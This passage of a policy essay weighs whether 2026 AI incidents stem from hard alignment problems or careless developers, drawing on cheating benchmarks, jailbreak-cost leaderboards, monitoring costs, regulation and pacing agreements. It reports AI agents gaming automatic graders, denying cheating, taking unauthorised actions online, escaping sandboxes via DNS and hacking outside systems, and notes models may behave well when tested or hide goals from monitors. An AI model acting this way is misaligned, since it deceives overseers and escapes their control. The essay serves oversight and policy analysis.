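Training could also explain the high rate of cheating. Google built Flash for long agentic tasks, and heavy training against automatic graders could have rewarded cheating, as it did at OpenAI. Google may also have learned how to reduce cheating between the two releases. If so, the high rate was due more to what Google didn't yet know in September than to carelessness.

If the release schedule explains the gap, then developer practice is part of the explanation after all. Plumb notes that 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash release in six weeks. A company can test its flagship thoroughly and rush its cheaper models, so the gap between Google's models could reflect a difference in care. Checking this would require a list of the tests Google ran on each model and the dates it ran them. Whatever the cause, the gap means that no single score can be treated as a grade for the whole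 company.

Another Gray Swan benchmark supports the same point. It measures how easily malicious text in a document or web page can hijack an agent. According to Faisal, Google's newest models were among the most resistant, which would be unlikely if the company were careless about everything.

### How far to trust the rates

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers cannot train on them directly. It pays for the public evaluations itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. However, Faisal notes that Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A buyer could learn from these what kinds of behaviour Gray Swan looks for, even without seeing the items in the public test.

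The small differences near the top deserve little weight. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, the same as Claude Fable 5.2, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A model would average 0.8 percent over 25 scenarios if it cheated in one run out of five in a single scenario and never in the other 24. Cheating as often in one more scenario would double that average. The evidence that OpenAI's best model cheats less than Anthropic's is therefore much weaker than the evidence that both cheat less than Grok 4.7.

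The measured rate also depends heavily on the tasks and on who is looking for cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026) audited 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Without instructions against cheating, all but one model cheated, and 37.1 percent of successful attempts involved cheating. The models succeeded in 41.5 percent of attempts, so they passed by cheating in about 15 percent of all attempts. The US standards agency NIST had earlier found cheating in 0.3 percent of its logs from the same benchmark, about a fiftieth of that rate. Some of the gap may come from newer models and different test conditions. NIST had cautioned that its figures showed what its tool detected, "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

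*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) offers a way around the detection problem. Testers plant a loophole in each task and automatically record whether the agent uses it, so the result does not depend on a judge's opinion of the transcript. However, the test counts only the use of planted loopholes.

Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. It cut the share of attempts with cheating by about three-quarters, from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. A developer that omits these few sentences of instruction has skipped a very easy safeguard. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the prompts. OpenAI's hundredfold improvement on ExploitGym looks exceptional by comparison, and it came from changing the harness as well as the prompt.

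These results make it risky to assume that 0.8 percent is the lowest rate current methods can reach, or that it would hold elsewhere. The rate has already fallen in newer models, from 14.1 percent of runs for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for its successor, Opus 5.5. But Gray Swan's scenarios are ordinary tasks, which strain an agent far less than ExploitGym did. GPT-6.2 Astra's low score is encouraging evidence that training can reduce cheating on tasks the developer has not seen, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in a repeat of ExploitGym.

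Safeguards against misuse give a cleaner comparison, because developers can add many of them to a finished model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a factor of a hundred. None of the attacks in the test succeeded against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheap to break. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting only of defences that other developers already use.

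Those defences are close to being known safeguards, so the gap is good evidence that developers' practices differ. But the gap concerns people misusing a model, and is not evidence of whether the same companies could train an agent to respect limits on its own.

### Do safety ratings predict anything?

Some organisations grade the companies instead of the models. The best-known rating is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. A panel of outside experts grades each company on areas such as risk assessment, its safety framework and how much it discloses. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D.

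Ranking the companies by their best scores in the table of cheating rates gives the same order a year later: OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, then Google, then xAI. With four companies and a tie at the top, luck alone would produce that match one time in twelve. The result is suggestive but fragile, because if Gemini 3.8 Flash represents Google instead of Gemini 4 Neon, Google drops below xAI and the match disappears. The index also includes some results from safety benchmarks, so it should agree with other benchmarks to some extent, however well or badly a company is managed.

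The grades do not match the record of serious incidents. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, with the highest grades, and Meta, with one of the lowest, had all disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. This is poor evidence that the grades are wrong, since companies that test and disclose more also report more incidents. However, a C+ did not protect Hugging Face. The experts could grade OpenAI's published rules, but they could not know whether on-call staff would stop a test when an alarm went off.

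### "Every major laboratory"

OpenAI answered California's lawsuit partly by arguing that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge. Plenty of evidence supports the factual claim. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks and caught all five cheating, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) describes a UK evaluation in which agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online.

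The same point came up in replies to *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong that blamed OpenAI's short-sightedness for its alignment troubles. One reader objected that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had cheated about as flagrantly as OpenAI's o3 in the same period, and considered this coincidence the most informative thing about either model. When the same fault appears at the same time in two companies with different managers, the managers are less likely to be the cause.

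But "every model cheated" is a low bar. A model that cheats in 0.8 percent of runs has a 91 percent chance of doing so at least once in 300 runs:

1 − 0.992^300 ≈ 0.91

Almost any test will find cheating in every model if it is run enough times, and a headline that every model cheated will hide an eightyfold difference in how often they did. Cheating by every model suggests that no developer can eliminate it yet, but this does not excuse a company whose models cheat in half their runs.

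Failures common to all companies can also come from a pressure they share. In the earlier table of illustrative incident rates, incidents at three companies raised the probability that the problem is hard to 0.86, assuming each company's practice was independent of the others'. If competition instead makes all three careful or all three careless, with equal odds, three incidents raise that probability only to 0.75, while the probability that all three were careless rises to 0.95. On these numbers, the argument that everyone has the problem counts more against the industry than in OpenAI's favour.

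The result depends on how often a careful company would fail at a hard problem, which the table puts at 0.30, against 0.70 for a careless one. If the figure for careful companies were 0.65, the probability of shared carelessness would fall to 0.63 and the probability of a hard problem would rise to 0.83. OpenAI's defence therefore needs evidence of how often careful developers fail at hard problems, not just a list of competitors with the same trouble.

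Some evidence suggests that shared competitive pressure doesn't fully explain why models cheat. Cheating rates fell from one Claude Opus model to the next, and from Gemini 3.8 Flash to the Gemini 4 models, while the companies continued to compete. Roughly constant pressure can't explain a rapid improvement, but better methods or customer complaints about agents that fake their work can. If the companies had only just discovered the methods behind these gains, the earlier failures were partly due to technical difficulty, but if the methods had been available for a year and nobody had prioritized them, the failures were due to developer practice.

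All the major developers also train agents by reinforcement learning, often with automatic graders, which reward a convincing fake as much as honest work. The resulting fault could be called technical or competitive, depending on whether a company could still sell a useful agent if it gave up the method or used it much more slowly.

OpenAI's argument applies only to failures that the laboratories share. Agents at several companies have cheated and broken out of tests, but the argument does not cover OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let ExploitGym continue after an alarm, unless its competitors have ignored similar alarms. No company has published records of how often its staff overrule alarms.

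## Would the same institutions handle a harder problem?

In the earlier worked example, confirming that a developer had been careless raised the forecast of failure on a later, harder problem from an initial 0.40 to 0.60. That forecast assumed that a careless developer stays careless. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the developer reforms completely before it reaches the harder problem. The forecast is then

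0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40

which is where it stood before the incident. How much a past failure should worry anyone therefore depends on how likely the company is to change.

### Why carelessness might persist

The pressure to hurry probably grows with the reward for being first. A company that rushed its tests to launch a chatbot before a rival would gain far more from being first with a system that could do most human work. The danger grows too, but a company may ignore the part that falls on others, as the firms in Gan's model do.

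Staff can also carry habits from harmless systems over to dangerous ones. Those who have seen many sandbox escapes cause no harm will expect the next one to be harmless too, which is how the normalisation of deviance worked at NASA.

A harder problem may also give fewer clear warnings. Users could see GPT-4o's flattery by typing in a silly business idea, but a more capable system might behave well whenever it recognises a test. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

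Some critics of AI companies think that these weaknesses could be fatal even if alignment is fairly easy, say as hard as building the steam engine. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has said he would expect developers to succeed if they only had to train away faults that are easy to detect. The critics reply that the failures of steam power's inventors were survivable. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and eventually gave up on improving it, but others made the design practical. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, apparently without brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and is said to have crashed it into a wall.

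The critics describe two ways a company could fail at an easy alignment problem if it can't recover from its first serious mistake. In the first, the company aligns a model that is not quite dangerous and then scales it up. Its methods fail on the larger model for a reason that some tinkering would fix, but the model passes the old tests and escapes before anyone can fix it. In the second, the company knows how to align the system but skips some of the work because a competitor is close. This requires only the sort of decision OpenAI made about GPT-4o's launch date, but with more at stake.

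This argument holds only if developers get no second chance. If dangerous systems fail in small ways first, developers can learn from those failures, as engineers learned from burst boilers. The Hugging Face attack was a failure that people survived and could study. But the critics are right that somebody still has to do the work of solving an easy problem, so evidence that alignment is easy would be only partly reassuring about a careless company.

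In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to specify how good a company would have to be to handle this harder problem. In *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, he called for trustworthy leaders, secrecy about dangerous ideas, strong security, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how alignment can fail, and enough resources to stay at least a year ahead of less cautious projects. He graded each on a scale from "token" through "improving" and "adequate" to "excellent". What counts as adequate depends on how hard the problem is, so a company can improve for years and still fall short.

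On understanding alignment, for example, a project is "improving" if its leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort. To be "adequate", it needs a technical leader with the skill to invent new safety measures and the power to get them adopted. It must also write down the assumptions its safety depends on and keep checking whether they are true. OpenAI failed that last requirement in 2026, when it went on treating its test agents as isolated after one of its teams had seen that they weren't.

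Outsiders would struggle to apply much of Yudkowsky's scale. He thought that people who lack the right understanding usually can't recognise it in others, and that a new project would more or less have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares to supply it, so a regulator can't use that standard. He also assumed that alignment is extremely hard, so a company's low grade isn't evidence of that difficulty. Company records could still show who had the authority to stop a run and whether anyone was checking the safety assumptions.

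### What happens when a company won't pay

Companies often say they don't depend on any single safety method, because they use several and one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that this works only if the methods fail for different reasons. If ten methods each fail 10 percent of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they always fail on the same occasions, that chance is 10 percent.

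Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. One condition is a developer's unwillingness to pay the "safety tax", meaning the extra cost or lost performance that comes with a safer method. This rules out two methods:

- Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own
- iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs, then train a stronger AI on the combined results

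Some cheap methods are still available, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one. But these share almost all their weaknesses. All three could fail if models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer turns out to be about as hard as producing it.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the three cheap methods always fail together, 10 percent of the time, and that the two expensive ones each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of everything else. For a company that uses all five, the chance of total failure is

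0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

A company that won't pay for the two expensive methods has a 0.1 chance of total failure, a hundred times as high as if it used them, though it can still truthfully say that it uses three methods. The real benefit of paying is less certain, because both expensive methods depart from how companies now train models and might not combine with the cheap ones.

The comparison rests on judgement rather than experiments, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They also found that a cheaper pair of methods, debate and representation engineering, would cover almost all seven conditions at moderate cost, if the two can be combined. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. A company using this pair would need some willingness to pay for safety, but not an extraordinary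 amount.

Dung and Mai did not study monitoring, which has its own safety tax. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of running the models it covers. A company that wants to avoid this cost has a reason to cut monitoring as well as the more expensive kinds of training, and the two protections would then fail together.

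### Why a company might do better next time

A company that releases a chatbot with known faults may be making a sensible choice. A bad film recommendation does little harm, customers complain, and the company can fix it within days. Catching every such error before release would cost more than the errors do. The same company might be far more careful with a product that could ruin it, as firms are in some equilibria of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

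Developers may be more careful when the stakes are higher, so ordinary chatbot mistakes are weak evidence of how they would handle a harder problem. But this does not explain what happened in July. OpenAI was already trying to match its care to the danger, but it misjudged where the danger was. It had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it "considered the highest-risk workloads", and that monitoring did not cover the hacking test. Higher stakes make a company more careful only if it knows which of its activities are dangerous, which is one of the hardest things to know with a new kind of AI system.

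Organisations also learn from accidents. After a frightening one, safety staff can get the budget and authority they had asked for. Managers can also fix one fault and move on, which the Columbia board warned about. OpenAI's conduct since July is some evidence of which happened there.

### OpenAI after July 2026

In late July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and product work continued. According to Forlini, the company had never paused any AI development over safety before. Anthropic, its closest rival, did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it would not need to if it followed its own safeguards, and that both companies were preparing to go public at the time. So a company in a close race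 can slow down alone, at least briefly.

The dates suggest that the attack did more than OpenAI's written rule to cause the pause. OpenAI's safety framework had committed it to pausing if a model reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, but the company concluded only on 7 August, after the pause had begun, that its coming model, Astra, might be at that level. OpenAI did tell reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The cause matters because a company that pauses in response to a scandal may need another scandal before it pauses again, whereas a company following a rule can pause without one.

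OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the largest run on 28 August and had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. Other changes lasted longer. In November the company described its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which EconoTimes summarises in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
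|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Required for training and tests in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools | Covers all activity by the most capable research models and all internal use of tools |
| Stopping a run | Staff should pause it if they can't rule out a severe alert within 30 minutes; automatic shutdown still in development | The system pauses work automatically if a model reaches the internet |
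| Authority | Rules on who can stop or restart a run still being written | Models must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and from there to the public |
| Largest training run | On hold until 28 August | No longer on hold |

OpenAI therefore kept and expanded the monitoring, and finished at least some of what it had promised in August. *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing power from training to safety work. Most of the evidence for these changes comes from OpenAI itself.

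OpenAI did less well on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found it could reach a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since it announced its improvements. Attackers have smuggled data through DNS for decades, so blocking this route was a known safeguard. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's kill switch also failed. By November OpenAI had a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and would also stop the output if the system itself went down.

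Containment failed again, but this time OpenAI's staff acted on the alarm. The company says its monitors detected the escape and that it paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In June, staff had let ExploitGym continue after an alarm.

News reports differ on what prompted this second pause. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents on 25 September. If so, publicity may have pushed the company to act. But OpenAI later said the pause began five days earlier, and an OpenAI researcher wrote at the time of the announcement that the models' work "remains stopped", which suggests that at least part of the pause was already under way.

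OpenAI has also run a test close to the repeat of ExploitGym that would show whether its training had changed the agents' behaviour. It took the hardest tasks and planted tempting targets around them in a simulated network. With its usual protections off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did, and it solved some of the tasks honestly. This large improvement suggests that July's behaviour was more preventable than it seemed at the time. However, OpenAI designed the test around an incident it had just studied, so Astra may have learned only to avoid that particular offence. Astra's score is also not evidence about every model the company trains, and the agent that escaped in September ran on a research model.

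The company's openness has improved less clearly. Australia's government said OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system. Chen said the known escapes all belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, but the September escape, which OpenAI disclosed on the day of his interview, doesn't fit that account. Employees can now propose incidents for public disclosure. If colleagues disagree about one, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, decides.

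*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The company and the researchers still disagree about why it dismissed them. If the researchers are right, OpenAI was making it riskier for staff to raise concerns even as it got better at noticing automated alerts.

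### Shuttles, self-driving cars and airliners

NASA also made reforms after the Challenger disaster. On the presidential commission's recommendation, it set up a safety office independent of the shuttle programme. The shuttle then flew 87 missions without losing a crew. Columbia was lost in 2003, 17 years after Challenger. The investigation board found that the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding and had little power over its decisions. Managers were working towards a fixed date in February 2004 for a piece of the space station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it. Engineers who worried about the foam strike had to prove the shuttle was in danger, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident.

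OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, states that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would put the burden of proof where the Columbia board wanted it. Under the practice of 27 June, a run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI calls full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star", so it has endorsed the principle without yet meeting that standard.

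Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the immediate cause was the human operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The news site The Information later revealed that a manager named Robbie Miller had emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the cars were often in accidents and the operators were poorly trained.

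Uber suspended its tests, put a second operator back in each car and began introducing a formal safety management system. These were sensible changes, but the company sold its self-driving unit in 2020, before its cars had driven enough to show whether the changes worked.

Cruise, a self-driving company owned by General Motors, had a different problem, which was how it disclosed a crash to regulators. In October 2023 another driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its response. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but nobody told the regulators about it in words. Staff had tried to show them a video instead, and a poor internet connection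 probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The lawyers blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise replaced most of its leaders, but General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so Cruise also left no long record after its reforms.

Commercial aviation is the best case of lasting improvement. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that the worldwide risk of death fell from one in 350,000 passenger boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and cockpit warnings account for part of that. The industry also changed how it handled reports of near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots,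 but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. In 1976 the US government started a confidential system for reporting near misses. NASA runs it, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can take away their licences.

Even aviation has relapsed. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and that the regulator had left too much of the safety approval to Boeing's staff. After the first crash, the regulator estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair.

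NASA and the airlines both had skilled engineers and plenty of rules. The difference was that airlines' warnings regularly reached people who did not answer to the manager with a deadline, including independent investigators, regulators and other airlines. NASA's safety office depended on the programme it was supposed to check. Boeing relapsed where outside supervision had weakened.

AI companies may find it harder to copy aviation than this suggests. Airlines fly similar aircraft on tens of thousands of flights a day, so a lesson from one near miss applies to many later flights. AI companies also get plenty of near misses, because they run enormous numbers of agents, but they replace their models every few months. Lessons about how one model tends to misbehave may not apply to the next, though lessons about who can stop a run should.

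### Which failures predict the next one

An ignored warning is a worse sign than a missing test. A company can add a test in a few days, but new tests will not help much if staff overrule warnings or cannot get them to anyone with the power to act.

If a company's tests catch half of all dangerous faults and its managers act on 30 percent of the results, the company stops 15 percent of the faults (0.5 × 0.3). Tests that catch 90 percent of faults would raise this only to 27 percent. Keeping the old tests but acting on 90 percent of the results would raise it to 45 percent.

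By this standard, xAI's image editor is a worse sign than its stale prompt of July 2025, because X's safety teams had repeatedly warned managers about sexual images. OpenAI's decision to let ExploitGym run on 27 June is a worse sign than Anthropic's failure to check for an open internet connection, unless Anthropic's staff also raised concerns that have not become public. In hindsight, people can find an ignored warning before almost any disaster, so a warning is stronger evidence if it was specific and reached somebody who could have acted. The alarm of 27 June meets that test better than the unease of GPT-4o's testers.

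No one has checked this rule against a large sample of companies, and the transport cases are few and well known because they went wrong. The rule also allows for a company to recover. OpenAI's response on 20 September is evidence that it had become more willing to stop, and anyone who thought its carelessness was permanent should now be less sure. But stopping was easy then, with reporters and lawmakers watching and no known launch that week. A similar response to an ambiguous alarm just before a major release would be much stronger evidence that OpenAI could be trusted with a harder problem.

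## What should change in strategy

An AI safety funder can pay for alignment research or for people who check what AI companies do. Which does more good depends on how hard alignment is and whether the companies would use the research. Treating each factor as binary gives four situations. The probabilities below come from the earlier worked example, after one incident at one developer and before anyone had investigated it.

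| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate institutions | 0.03: spread the methods that work and keep testing | 0.19: pay for alignment research and give careful developers time to finish it |
| Inadequate institutions | 0.32: make companies use the safeguards they already have | 0.45: slow down, improve oversight and look for protections that need little care |

A wrong guess about the cause of these incidents wastes effort. If the safety problem itself is hard and governments only enforce known safeguards, companies can follow every rule and still fail. If the companies are the weak point, good research may go unused where it matters, as OpenAI's monitors did during the hacking test of July 2026.

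"Hard" also covers a wide range. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic could manage if safety mainly requires excellent operations and sincere concern. If the problems go well beyond that, he writes, things look "rather grim for everyone". If a careful company's methods can't solve the problem, it can do little except wait.

### Three ways to lower the forecast

In the earlier forecast, a careful developer fails on a later, harder problem with probability 0.2 and a careless one with probability 0.6. Compare three ways to reduce that risk:

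- Research that needs care halves the chance of failure, but only at developers that apply it carefully.
- Oversight turns a third of careless developers into careful ones.
- Default protection is a method so cheap and simple that it halves the chance of failure everywhere.

These effect sizes are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. The columns show the forecast before and after the incident. Before it, the developer is as likely to be careless as careful.

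| | Probability of carelessness 0.5 | Probability of carelessness 0.774 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Research that needs care | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Oversight | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Default protection | 0.20 | 0.25 |

After the incident, for example, oversight lowers the probability of carelessness from 0.774 to 0.516, and the forecast becomes 0.41 (0.484 × 0.2 + 0.516 × 0.6).

Evidence of bad practice makes oversight more valuable and makes research that developers must apply carefully less valuable, because fewer of them would apply it properly. On these numbers, oversight is the better choice once the probability of carelessness passes 43 percent. But the two also help each other, since after the incident the research lowers the forecast by 0.02 on its own, but by 0.05 if the oversight has already worked.

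Default protection does better partly because the example assumes it has a large effect, but it would still match oversight after the incident if it cut failures by only a fifth. Researchers could therefore do more good with a modestly effective method that still works when used carelessly than with an excellent one that doesn't. They could test and report how well a method works when someone applies it badly, for example with a missing prompt or the wrong settings. Companies can build default protection too, by making monitors start with every test unless a named person turns them off.

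The case for oversight weakens if the problem is so hard that care barely helps. If careful developers fail with probability 0.55 instead of 0.2, oversight after the incident lowers the forecast by about 0.01, while research that needs care lowers it by 0.06.

Default protection could encourage firms to race, a drawback that the table leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of two competing firms, both can hold back if the disaster rate is 0.9, but they would rather race if it is below 0.5. A method that cut the rate from 0.9 to 0.45 would remove their reason to hold back, and the public could end up less safe. Such methods may therefore need to come with some limit on the speed of development.

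### Matching the measure to the fault

Requiring developers to report incidents counters secrecy. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains that California's SB 53 generally requires large developers to tell the state within 15 days when loss of control of a model causes injury or damage, and within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The alarm of 27 June probably would not have required a report, because the agents had not yet harmed anyone outside OpenAI. OpenAI also could not have reported the attack on Hugging Face before 20 July, because it did not know about it.

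In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to make companies monitor models during training and testing. Such a rule would have directly addressed the missing monitors, but not the decision in June to let the test run after an alarm. That decision calls for a rule on who must stop a test and when.

Publishing incidents would help other developers as well as regulators. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) describes an October letter that also asks for AI breaches to be made public. United Airlines' warning about a Virginia mountain never reached TWA. An AI company that finds an open internet connection in its test environment may likewise have found a problem that its competitors need to check for that day.

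Independent investigators with legal access could also see records that a developer would not choose to share. METR and Redwood saw mostly the week of records that OpenAI chose to give them. An investigator who could demand the on-call messages of 27 June, and question the people who wrote them, could find out why the test continued. Auditors and evaluators don't necessarily do this, because they usually check whether a control works, not why somebody ignored it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups (2026) asked the Senate in September for mandatory, independent audits, arguing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

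Whistleblower protection helps when managers don't pass a warning on. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report of 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The coalition's letter mentions whistleblower protection but leaves it out of its minimum demands. It seems to deserve higher priority, because an auditor may not know what to ask until an employee explains where to look. A useful law would name the regulators and evaluators that staff may give confidential information to. OpenAI and Tomek Korbak disagree about how he communicated with METR, and such a law would have made clearer what he was allowed to do.

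Liability corrects the tendency to ignore harm to others, because a company that has to pay outsiders for the damage its AI agents do will take more of the danger it adds into account. The form of liability also affects honesty. If a company must pay however careful it was, it saves no money by calling the failure a hard problem or by not recording which tests it skipped.

In early December 2026, Congress had three substantial bills on frontier AI before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

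| Bill | Main control | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Binding standards, liability to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies |

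A rule that applies only to releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The SAFE AI Act would cover more than releases. Its evaluators would test models before internal use, and the government could demand "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Depending on how officials used that power, it could cover how a company runs a hacking test.

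The SAFE AI Act's emergency powers to halt development would start almost immediately, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If models keep improving at the doubled rate that METR estimated for Anthropic, those 18 months will bring as much progress as three years used to. Companies and state governments will have to provide safeguards in the meantime.

### Agreements to slow down

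"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by late July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development later. It does not ask anyone to slow down now. According to the statement, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Its immediate concern is AI that automates AI research, and so improves faster than people can understand or control it.

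Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement. But the signatories want different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than panic. John Schulman of the AI developer Thinking Machines would prefer companies to design the mechanism voluntarily before the government steps in. The statement is therefore good evidence that many insiders feel unable to slow down alone, but it gives little reason to think they would accept any particular limit.

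On 3 September, five state legislators who sponsored AI safety laws called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) did not propose a speed or a penalty, and presented the agreement as an addition to government action.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, concerns checking instead of speed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

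1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

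The board committee is the most promising part, because warnings could reach it without going through managers who have a deadline to meet. It would meet too rarely to handle an overnight alarm, but it could require a rule for the people who do. The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding, while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors, Hashim and colleagues report.

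Gan applied his model of three racing companies to the accord and found that the accord would not slow them, because each would still gain as much by going faster. Audits could push companies to do more safety work. But even if every company raised the share of its computing power that it spends on safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75 to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule on speed. The reasoning is more reliable than the percentages, because companies still have a reason to hurry if audits don't change the reward for arriving first.

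In the same model, if every company published its capability findings immediately, they would all slow to the coordinated pace, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its own research added. But real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and publication would also help foreign rivals.

### Cost, captured regulators and rivals

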